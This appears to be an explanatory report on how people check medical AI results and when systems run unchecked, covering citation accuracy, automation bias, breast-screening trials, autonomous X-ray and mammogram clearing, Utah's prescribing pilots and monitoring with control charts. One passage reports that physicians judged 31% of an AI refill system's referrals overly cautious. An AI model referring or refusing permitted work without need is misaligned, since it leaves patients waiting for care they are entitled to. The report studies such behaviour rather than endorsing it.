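A citation gives a reviewer something to check outside the AI's text, but even an accurate citation doesn't make the advice right for the patient. Suppose a language model recommends a drug for an infection and cites a real guideline that does recommend it. If the guideline covers only people with healthy kidneys and the patient has kidney failure, the guideline doesn't support giving this patient the drug.

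Software can often check that a source exists and supports a statement. Researchers at Stanford HAI, an AI institute, measured whether each link opened a real page, whether at least one cited source supported each statement, and whether every statement in an answer had support. The last standard is hard for long answers to meet. If each statement independently has a 90% chance of being supported, only about 35% of ten-statement answers will be fully supported (0.9¹⁰).

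A bad reference can be a sign of a wrong answer. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 answered 159 of 203 orthopaedic exam questions correctly. The researchers checked its references for all 44 wrong answers and for 44 of the right ones. They found a fabricated or misrepresented reference in 22 of the wrong answers and 7 of the right ones. If the other right answers had bad references at the same rate, an answer with a bad reference would be wrong about 47% of the time, and an answer with sound references about 14% of the time. A reviewer who rejected only the answers with bad references would still accept half of the wrong answers.

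Giving a model the right document makes it cite sources more often, but it may still use the document incorrectly. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* tested models on questions about a clinical guideline. A version of ChatGPT that could search the guideline cited it in 89.3% of its answers, often with the chapter and recommendation number. Models that could not search it rarely cited an authoritative source. However, the version with search had a hallucination rate of 7.3%, while three of the models without search had lower rates, from 1.3% to 5.3%. The citations made its answers easier to check, but reviewers would still need to check them.

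Even a correct conclusion can have poor support. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, asked three language models to check 97 published clinical trials for flaws that could bias their results, such as poor randomisation or missing data. The models answered standard questions about each trial and explained their answers. They assessed research papers, not patients, although Ashoo cites this work as a study of medical assessments.

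For each answer, a search program retrieved five passages from the trial report. GPT-5 classified these passages as supporting the answer, contradicting it or doing neither. The passages supported only 60% to 65% of the answers, depending on the model. For every trial, GPT-5 had matched the human reviewers on whether the overall risk of bias was high, but the passages supported only about 63% of its overall conclusions.

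Some of the other 35% to 40% probably had support in the report that was not among the five retrieved passages, because support rose when the search program retrieved more. The result also depended on which model was the judge. GPT-3.5 found less support than GPT-5 in the same material, and GPT-5 was judging its own answers as well as those of other models. An unsupported reason doesn't show whether the conclusion is wrong, so a reviewer still has to read the report.

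Ashoo finds little direct evidence on how well physicians notice a wrong conclusion when every citation is accurate. A model's explanation is of limited help because the model also generates the explanation, which may not describe how it reached its answer.

### Warnings and confidence colours

A warning can direct a doctor's attention to the results that most need it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had prior AI training. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

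The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating was an average across three language models from different families. Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In Qazi's similar trial, errors in three of six cases had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, so warnings might offset roughly half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the trials used different models and the confidence interval is wide.

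The trial tested the benchmark figure and the coloured ratings together, so it can't show which of them helped. A hospital can display a benchmark figure at almost no cost, but the ratings require three more models to examine every case. Such a figure could also do harm. Schlicker and colleagues suspected that an advertised accuracy of 96% had made their participants doubt themselves.

The ratings also depend on language models that may make the original error too. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, three leading models from different companies were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A physician who sees a reassuring colour on a wrong answer could be less alert than one who sees no colour.

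Warnings are also less reliable when errors are rare. Suppose a warning light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, about 89% of red lights are correct. If 30 in 1,000 are wrong, the light turns red for 24 wrong recommendations and 97 right ones, so only about one red light in five is correct. Doctors who see mostly false warnings may begin to ignore them, and a trial with six cases is too short to show whether they do.

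### Planted errors and feedback

Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then shows the screener whether they caught each one. A hospital could do something similar by adding an error to an occasional AI draft and telling the doctor afterwards. The hospital's software would have to correct the draft before it entered the patient's record, even if the doctor missed the error.

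A hospital could directly measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in the analyses they check, but it would need to plant many. If a doctor catches five of ten planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is 19% to 81%. If a department catches 50 of 100, the interval is 40% to 60%. The hospital could therefore get a useful estimate for a department long before it could get one for an individual doctor.

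Telling doctors the outcome might also keep them alert when real errors are rare. The experiments with planted errors don't establish this, because they used the errors to test doctors rather than to train them. In Yu's study, every doctor learned the true diagnosis after each case, so there was no comparison group without feedback. Doctors might also get better at spotting only the kinds of error a hospital plants.

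### Two readers and an AI in breast screening

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, a practice called double reading, and a further step settles any disagreement. Some cancers still go undetected, and those diagnosed before the next screening round are called interval cancers.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, summarise how the AI-supported version divided the work:

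1. The software, Transpara, scores the mammogram for the risk of cancer.
2. If the risk is low or intermediate, one radiologist reads the mammogram. If it is high, two radiologists do.
3. The software gives the radiologists decision support, including marks on suspicious areas.
4. The radiologists, not the software, decide whether to call the woman back for more tests.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the trial's main results.

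| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would be acceptable if interval cancers were at most 20% more common than with double reading. They were 12% less common, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% less common to 18% more common, so AI-supported screening passed narrowly. The trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

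The rise in sensitivity is firmer evidence of improvement, but it came mainly from finding more cancers at screening. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening, 1.4 more than without it, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, to 1.55. Sensitivity with AI was therefore 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Most of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening round. Finding them early may still help some women, but others may receive treatment for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

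The interval cancers in the AI group also included fewer invasive tumours (75 versus 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 versus 48). These counts are encouraging, but the researchers present them only as descriptive results. The trial changed both the number of readers and the information they saw, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The German PRAIM study (2025) was larger, with 463,094 women, but it was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.7 without it, and called back a similar share of women in both groups. If radiologists tended to use the AI for women who were more likely to have cancer, some of the difference would have appeared even if the AI didn't help. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that researchers measured. The 2025 results also did not include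 interval cancers, so they can't show how many cancers each method missed. PRAIM does add evidence from routine use, where radiologists could ignore the software.

### AI as a third reader

A hospital can add the AI to the two radiologists instead of using it to replace a reading. Lehnen and colleagues tried this with 15,356 women in the German screening programme. The radiologists judged each mammogram without seeing the AI's score. If either radiologist or the AI flagged it, the case went to a meeting of both radiologists and a programme director, who could see the AI's result. The last column below is an estimate from the same data.

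| | Two radiologists | Two radiologists and AI | One radiologist and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 105 | 115 | about 110 |
| Cases discussed | 1,403 | 2,264 | 1,848 |
| Women called back | 689 | 838 | 704 |

The AI led to ten more cancer diagnoses. For each one, there were about 86 more discussions and 15 more women were called back. Reviewers at the meetings rejected most of the AI's additional suggestions, so they did not simply follow it. But if a rejected case contained a cancer, the study would not have counted it. The study also left out cancers that both radiologists and the AI missed, so the true sensitivity of every combination is lower than these figures.

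The radiologists and the AI missed different cancers. Of the ten that only the AI found, nine were invasive, all of a type that usually grows slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, and four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Because the radiologists had judged the mammograms without the AI, its misses could not have made them search less carefully.

Other programmes have handled the additional suggestions with less discussion. Lehnen's team describes a study by Ng and colleagues in which a single radiologist reviewed the cases that only the AI had flagged. Cancer detection was 7% higher than with ordinary double reading.

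### How second readers treat an AI's opinion

When the AI reads first and a radiologist sees its marks, the second reading is no longer independent. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, using past mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers. For each woman, they saw marks from either an AI or one of five other radiologists, and half the time they knew which.

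| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 83.6% | 71.5% |
| AI, then second reader | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Radiologists alone (average) | 84.3% | 84.5% |
| Radiologist, then second reader | 90.7% | 83.6% |

The second readers removed many of the AI's false alarms but found few of the cancers it had missed. When the first reader was human, the second readers raised sensitivity by about six percentage points. Final decisions were less accurate overall when the AI read first, mainly because it raised more false alarms than the human first readers did.

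When Sossavi and colleagues then compared first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reading came from the AI. Second readers were therefore more willing to correct the AI than to correct a colleague, at least when the AI raised a false alarm. They also corrected more errors when they knew who or what had made the first reading (19.1% versus 13.6%), so hiding the source seems to offer no advantage.

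Second readers also corrected some kinds of error more often than others. They rejected 63% of the AI's marks on harmless large calcium deposits but only 21% of its marks on benign masses, which look more like cancer. Removing a false mark is also easier than finding an unmarked cancer. Across human and AI first readers, the second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms but only 20 of 52 missed cancers.

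The second readers knew this was a study and had read a summary of the AI's common mistakes, so they may have been more suspicious than usual. Cancer was also far more common than in ordinary screening. One of the researchers works for Hera-MI, the company that makes the AI.

### Better results with individual errors still missed

In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists gave the right category for only 45.5% of mammograms when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right, according to Sánchez. Inexperienced readers gave the right category for 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong.

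A screening trial can succeed despite such errors because its results combine all cases, including the many that the AI gets right. The hypothetical figures below are for 100 cancers, with totals close to the sensitivities in MASAI.

| | Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks the cancer | 88 | 66 | 77 |
| AI misses the cancer | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 81 |

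The AI helps radiologists find 11 cancers they would otherwise have overlooked, but it also leads them to overlook four they would have found without it. Their sensitivity rises by seven percentage points, even though they now find only a third of the cancers that the AI misses.

In a workflow like MASAI's, a low score from the software can weaken human review in two ways, because only one radiologist reads the mammogram and that radiologist may find the score reassuring. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a good overall test because they include cancers that the software scored low and the radiologist then missed. But a low number of interval cancers doesn't show that radiologists notice the AI's mistakes, so a hospital that later installs a worse version of the software couldn't count on them to catch its errors.

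Doctors in routine care may also be less influenced by AI than participants in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations. The researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes whether the chatbot had been involved and did little better than chance. They take this as evidence that doctors did not simply copy its assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually suggested what the doctors would have written anyway, and the test could not show whether doctors noticed the chatbot's errors.

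### The time that review takes

A system saves time only if using it and checking its result takes less time than doing the task without it. In diagnosis, the savings have sometimes been small. In the 2024 trial in which a language model alone outscored the physicians who could consult it, physicians with access to the model took 519 seconds per case and those without it took 565, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. That difference could be due to chance. MDedge reports that in another 2024 study, at the University of California San Diego, doctors spent more time answering patients' messages when they used language models.

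Finding every error in a generated text can take far longer than a doctor would spend writing it. In 2024, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel examined 100 medical summaries from GPT-4o and Llama-3 and found hallucinations in almost all of them (MedCity News, 2024). A trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label one summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena. These models are now old, and ordinary review would be quicker than this detailed research work but would find fewer errors.

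In breast screening, the saving in work is clearer because the AI replaces a reading instead of producing text for someone to check. If 90% of mammograms go to one radiologist and 10% to two, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. In the MASAI trial, the reduction was about 44%. Adding AI as a third reader increases the work, because both radiologists still read every mammogram and then have more cases to discuss.

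A hospital could save time on generated text by checking some of it more thoroughly than the rest. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 summaries, 30 of which contain an error. A doctor would need ten minutes to write each summary. Skimming one takes a minute and catches a sixth of the errors, while a thorough check takes eight minutes and catches half. The warning light from the earlier example turns red for 121 summaries, including 24 of the 30 with errors.

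| Method | Doctors' time | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skim every summary | 17 hours | 5 | 25 |
| Check red ones thoroughly, skim the rest | 31 hours | 13 | 17 |
| Check every summary thoroughly | 133 hours | 15 | 15 |
| Write every summary without AI | 167 hours | – | – |

Checking every summary thoroughly uses up four-fifths of the time that the AI was supposed to save. Thoroughly checking only the summaries with a red light catches almost as many errors in less than a quarter of the time. This advantage depends on the light being as accurate on the hospital's own summaries as in this example. It would also shrink if doctors stopped reading the summaries without a red light, six of which contain an error.

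## When can a result be used without a person checking it?

Laboratories release many routine blood results that nobody has looked at. Since 2018, regulators have also allowed a few systems to read medical images autonomously, meaning that no person examines the case before the result is used. In 2026, Utah began trials of systems that issue prescriptions.

### Marking, suggesting and issuing

Breast-screening programs vary in their autonomy. Since the early 2000s, companies have sold programs that mark areas for a radiologist to look at, without judging how suspicious they are. Most newer programs also rate how suspicious those areas are, which amounts to suggesting a diagnosis, but a radiologist still reads the image and decides. An autonomous program issues the report in place of the radiologist. Vara, a Berlin company that sells breast-screening software, uses these distinctions to explain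 why it calls only its newest product autonomous.

A program can also issue some results itself and leave the rest to people. The risk then depends on who could still notice an error. Further tests usually correct a false positive, but a false negative may go unnoticed until the next screening or until symptoms appear. If the software prescribes an unsuitable drug, a pharmacist or the patient may notice.

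### Diabetic eye screening

The FDA authorised the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine, IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), in April 2018, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. IDx-DR checks photographs taken at primary care clinics for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, without a clinician interpreting them.

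Screening for diabetic retinopathy suits autonomous use better than most tasks because the software looks for one disease in one kind of photograph, and many primary care clinics have nobody on site who can read the photographs. Autonomous eye screening is also becoming an ordinary medical service in the US. In July 2026, Medicare proposed a separate payment category for software-based services that would include retinal AI for diabetic retinopathy from 2027, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

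### Chest X-rays reported as normal

A chest X-ray can show dozens of different abnormalities, so software that reports one as normal has to rule out all of them. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of software that sorts normal X-rays from abnormal ones. Pooled sensitivity was 97.8%. Pooled specificity was 94.8%, but its confidence interval ran from 53.0% to 99.7%, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to how many normal X-rays a particular hospital could clear.

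The table shows the three largest studies and one from a hospital in Singapore. The fourth column gives error rates calculated from the review's counts.

| | X-rays | Share cleared | Abnormal X-rays among those cleared | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 (1 in 1,250) | 96.2% |
| Several sites, India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 (1 in 1,000) | 66.7% |
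| Preventive examinations, Russia | 575,549 | 54.8% | 290 (1 in 1,090) | 99.9% |
| Hospital patients, Singapore | 20,944 | 28.6% | 299 (1 in 20) | 97.6% |

The Indian system missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, yet only one in 1,000 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal, because very few of the X-rays it read were abnormal. The Singapore system found nearly all the abnormal X-rays, but one in 20 of those it cleared was abnormal, because about 61% of the hospital's X-rays were abnormal. A hospital needs to know both what share of abnormal X-rays a system finds and what share of the X-rays it clears are abnormal, using figures from patients like its own.

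The Russian sensitivity figure is probably too high. The review counts all 260,058 X-rays that the software did not clear as truly abnormal. That would mean 45% of people at preventive examinations had an abnormal X-ray, but the review gives the usual share as 1% to 20%. With the 290 misses, sensitivity would be 99.0% if the true share was 5%, and 95.0% if it was 1%.

The evidence is thin for Vasilev and colleagues' conclusion that such systems are ready for clinical practice. Only two of the 11 studies were prospective, and the reviewers rated five as having a high risk of bias, including three of the four in the table. The only large study under real-world conditions was the Russian one, which Vasilev also led. The counts also don't show how serious the missed abnormalities were, or whether a radiologist would have noticed them.

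### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

On September 2, 2026, Vara announced that it had received European certification for software that reports some screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The software may do this only for examinations it classifies as clearly normal. Every other examination still goes to at least one radiologist. The certificate covers organised screening programmes, so it excludes women who have symptoms or are having further tests. Vara says around 97% of screening mammograms are normal.

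The certificate shows that a notified body, an organisation that assesses medical devices for the European market, accepted Vara's evidence, but Vara has not named the body. Vara's article about the certification doesn't give the share of examinations the software clears or the number of cancers among them. Vara describes the PRAIM study as the foundation for the certification, but radiologists in PRAIM read the mammograms with AI support, so the study did not test autonomous reporting. Vara funded the study, according to MedTech Dive. Vara also says that a monitoring system will return a clinic to full radiologist reading if performance moves outside set limits, but this claim also comes only from the company.

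Double reading is the European standard, and national guidelines determine whether a screening programme may depart from it. Guidelines that require human readers would have to change before a programme could use the feature to leave some mammograms unread by a person. Vara says no autonomous product for breast screening existed until now, so guideline writers had none to consider. It doesn't expect programmes to adopt the feature immediately.

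### Twelve missed cancers

Suppose 100,000 women have a screening mammogram and 600 of them have cancer. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports a similar rate in Norway, where screening found cancer in 0.63% of women in 2024. Suppose also that an AI clears half of the examinations, including those of 12 (2%) of the women with cancer.

| | AI clears | Radiologists read | Total |
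|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Cancers | 12 | 588 | 600 |
| Share with cancer | 1 in 4,167 | 1 in 85 | 1 in 167 |

The AI misses 12 cancers, and the harm from removing the radiologists depends on how many of those they would have found. Standard double reading had a sensitivity of 73.8% in the MASAI trial, and at that rate they would have found about nine. The true number is probably lower, because a cancer that the software rates as clearly normal may also be hard for people to see. It is unlikely to be zero, since the radiologists in Lehnen's German study found 13 cancers that the AI had missed.

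A screening programme could run a silent trial to measure how often radiologists detect cancers that the AI misses. Two radiologists would read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and researchers would count the cancers they found among the examinations the AI would have cleared. But even 100,000 women would provide only 12 cancers that the AI missed. If the radiologists found four of them, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would run from 10% to 65%. The researchers would also have to wait for interval cancers to learn how many cancers both the AI and the radiologists had missed.

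Letting the AI clear mammograms also spares some healthy women the needless tests and worry of a false alarm. Double reading in MASAI had a specificity of 98.5%. At that rate, radiologists would call back about 750 of the 49,988 healthy women whose examinations the AI clears. The real number would probably be smaller, because these mammograms look more normal than average.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

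Utah lets companies test AI systems that would otherwise break state rules, under agreements that initially last up to a year. Its prescribing pilots begin with physicians checking every prescription and reduce the checks in steps.

A company called Doctronic runs the first of these pilots, which covers renewals of about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares this with a national prescription database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) planned three phases:

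1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews each renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

With about 190 drugs, 250 patients would provide little more than one case per drug. The state later tightened the rule. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance, and the state must still approve the step. The office also removed flecainide and butalbital from the list.

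Nolla Health began a more ambitious pilot on October 5, 2026. Its app issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne, using photographs of the patient's face and a questionnaire. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the app can choose among eight topical treatments. Physicians check every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400, they check prescriptions weekly, after the app has sent them. After that, they check at least 10% each month.

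To advance, Nolla's system must agree with the physicians in at least 95% of cases and must never miss a reason to refuse treatment or refer the patient, such as pregnancy or severe acne. If a patient has a severe adverse event, the pilot returns to full human review.

One hundred patients is a small sample for such a decision. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. The test of hard stops is even weaker, because it depends only on the patients who have one. If ten of the 100 patients had a hard stop and the system caught all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (the 95% upper bound).

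Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports the company's claim that its system agreed with doctors in over 96% of cases in internal tests. Both figures come from the company. The main protection for patients is the choice of drugs, since the most likely side effects of acne creams and gels are redness, dryness and peeling.

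### Results from the refill pilot

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, when physicians were still reviewing every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

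For every 1,000 requests, the system would recommend about 720 renewals, and a physician would question about 65 of them. A second physician reviewed each questioned case. At least one physician found the decision appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals, so both physicians would question about 22 renewals per 1,000 requests.

The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. That review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it, whereas a second look at the approved renewals might have raised new doubts. The choice of measure could decide whether a system advances, since 97% agreement would meet the 95% standard that applies to Nolla but 91% would not.

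The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about an important symptom, the reviewer might have had no way to know. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This suggests that many disagreements were ordinary differences of opinion, but it doesn't address the missing information. The state has started an independent evaluation.

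According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state after about three months, and Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately tricking the system. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Physicians had approved every renewal, so there was also no evidence from these months about what happens to patients without that approval.

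Doctronic's application cited an earlier study in which the company's AI and clinicians agreed on the treatment plan in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. As with Vara and PRAIM, the study tested a different task from the one the company wanted to automate.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the board asked for the pilot to be suspended because renewing a prescription can require a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that physicians were still approving every renewal and that the system would have to prove consistently safe before the next phase. The pilot continued. In Nolla's pilot, a physician chosen by the board oversees the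 reviews.

### When removing the reviewer makes sense

The first argument for using results without a person checking them is that reviewers can be less accurate than the system. In Schlicker's heart-sound experiment, participants were less accurate than the AI until the AI began to fail. In a trial of diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 alone outscored physicians who could consult it. A reviewer who rejects more correct results than wrong ones makes the system less accurate.

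This argument is strongest when the reviewer sees only what the software sees, as in the first phase of the refill pilot, and weaker when the reviewer can examine the patient or ask further questions. The argument also depends on the software being as accurate in use as it was in the test. After the AI in the heart-sound experiment failed, participants still rejected more than half of its wrong recommendations, while a clinic with no reviewer would have accepted them all.

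Review also takes time that could be used to help other patients. If a radiologist spent one minute on each of the 50,000 mammograms that the AI clears in the example, they would spend 833 hours and find at most 12 cancers. If they found four, that would be about 208 hours per cancer. In the same time, they could review the other 50,000 mammograms and find up to 588 cancers.

A shortage of radiologists doesn't by itself justify leaving mammograms unread by a person. Double reading of 100,000 mammograms takes 200,000 readings. AI could halve that number either by clearing half the mammograms with no reader or by replacing one of the two radiologists for every woman. With the second method, a person still sees every mammogram. Autonomous clearing therefore needs another advantage, such as keeping two radiologists for each of the remaining women or reducing the work further when a programme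 combines both methods.

The time saved may also be modest. Hovda and colleagues estimate that reading screening mammograms takes up only 9% of radiologists' work at Norwegian breast centres, partly because each reading is quick. Halving the readings would save 3.3 of 70.7 full-time positions. If the AI caused radiologists to call back 5.5% of women instead of 3.2%, the extra examinations would require 4.6 positions, more than the 3.3 saved.

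A shortage of physicians is a stronger argument for unchecked use where patients would otherwise face a long wait or get no care. Doctronic stated in its application that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. A patient there who runs out of blood-pressure tablets may go without them while waiting for an appointment. It is then fair to compare the system's errors with the harm from missed treatment, but the pilot has not yet measured either without physicians checking the system's decisions.

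### When one fault reaches many patients

A software fault can affect every clinic that uses the software at once, whereas radiologists make different mistakes from one another, and one who has a bad month affects only the mammograms they read. The file-format fault in the kidney-ultrasound model produced false warnings. A fault that made a model call sick patients healthy would be harder to notice because fewer patients would come back for tests.

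Vara reports that German clinics use its software for more than 250,000 screenings a month. Suppose a supplier of that size cleared half of the examinations autonomously. At the rates in the earlier example, the screenings would include 1,500 cancers a month, and the software would clear 30 of them. If a fault raised the share of cancers it cleared from 2% to 20%, it would clear 300. Nobody would read those mammograms, so only monitoring or the cancers that appeared later could reveal the fault.

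A system can pass a very large test and still be unreliable for rare conditions. If a type of tumour makes up 2% of cancers, a test on 100,000 women includes only about 12 cases of it. A system that found all 12 could still miss up to 22% of such tumours. Those misses would hardly change the overall error rate, because so few patients have this type. Human readers may also be poor at recognising rare tumours, but a radiologist who sees something unfamiliar can ask a colleague.

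These objections are stronger when an error is serious and hard to reverse, when clinics often change their equipment, or when the software covers many conditions. They are weaker for a narrow task with frequent, visible outcomes. Utah's policy office is similarly less willing to allow a test when a wrong answer would cause greater harm that is harder to undo. So far, it has excluded emergency care, unstable patients and controlled substances from its pilots.

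A company may also widen a task after a regulator has approved the narrow version. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, warned in a commentary on the Doctronic pilot that later changes may not get the same scrutiny as the original system. Doctronic hopes to add drugs that its first list left out, such as injections for diabetes, and Nolla's chief medical adviser would like to treat acne patients from the age of 13. Agreement on acne creams for adults would be weak evidence for either change.

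## How are errors found once a system is in use?

A hospital can notice some faults within minutes, such as software that has stopped running. Others become visible only when patients' diagnoses are known, which may take years. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) separates technical signals, such as changes in the input data or slow processing, from clinical ones, such as missed cases and late diagnoses. Technical signals usually appear first, but they are weak evidence of whether the results are right.

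### What a hospital can see at once

The easiest errors to find are those where the software doesn't run properly. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes software that runs imaging models at a Montreal hospital and other sites. For each scan, the software records which version of a model ran, how long it took and whether it finished. If a model didn't run, the log shows whether it was skipped deliberately, for example because it doesn't support that view, or failed, for example because image data was missing. Without such a log, a doctor might mistake a scan that no model analysed for one with no findings.

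Errors can also occur before an image reaches the model. *State of the AI* describes an institution where a router uses the information stored with each image to select which algorithms to run. If that information is wrong, the image may go to the wrong algorithm or to none. The institution began developing its own algorithms in 2019 but did not monitor them in earnest until spring 2024.

A hospital can also count how often the software gives each result. Suppose a breast-screening site examines 1,000 women a month and its software normally clears half of the mammograms. The monthly count of cleared mammograms typically varies by about 16 around 500 by chance, so a jump to 550 would stand out within a month. But a fault that affects only women with cancer would barely change the count. If six of the 1,000 women have cancer and the software starts clearing 20% of such women's mammograms instead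 of 2%, it clears only about one more mammogram a month.

A change in the input data doesn't always make results worse, so *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends separate statistical tests for changed data and for worse performance. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes that most research on detecting data changes doesn't measure their effect on performance. Measures of overall performance can also hide a problem. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites work by Chi and colleagues (2022) in which a model's probabilities became less accurate while its ability to rank patients by risk stayed fairly stable.

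### A year to notice missed cancers

A biopsy can confirm a suspected cancer within weeks, but missed cancers are discovered much later. Suppose the same site has six cancers a month to find and normally detects 80% of them, but a fault lowers this to 60%. The site doesn't know how many it has missed, only how many it has detected, which falls from an average of 4.8 a month to 3.6.

That number also varies by chance, typically by about the square root of its expected value.

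| Time since the fault began | Detections expected without the fault | Detections expected with it | Gap | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 months | 14.4 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 6 months | 28.8 | 21.6 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| 12 months | 57.6 | 43.2 | 14.4 | 7.6 |

After a year, the gap is about 14 cancers, nearly twice the typical chance variation. If the site investigates when detections fall short by twice that variation, it has roughly an even chance of noticing the fault by then. Requiring three times the variation would reduce false alarms, but the site would need about two and a half years to have the same chance.

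Outcomes can also make a useful system look worse than it is. Suppose a model warns about 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors act on the warnings and keep 20 of those 40 from deteriorating. The share of warnings that seem correct falls from 40% to 20%, although the model is as accurate as before. If developers retrained the model on these records, it might learn that such patients are safe. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* describes research in which monitoring that accounted for this effect could avoid harmful retraining.

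### Control charts

A control chart tracks a measurement over time and raises an alarm when the measurement crosses a limit. One common type, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, adds up small shortfalls, so a lasting decline can trigger an alarm even if no single month looks unusual.

For the screening site, the chart could use a reference value of 4.2 detections a month, halfway between the normal average and the average with the fault. Each month, the chart adds 4.2 minus the number of detections to a running total, which never goes below zero.

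| Month | Detections | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | +1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 4 | +0.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2 | +2.2 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 3 | +1.2 | 4.8 |

With a limit of 4, the alarm would sound in month 5. But a site with no fault would typically cross such a low limit by chance within a year or two.

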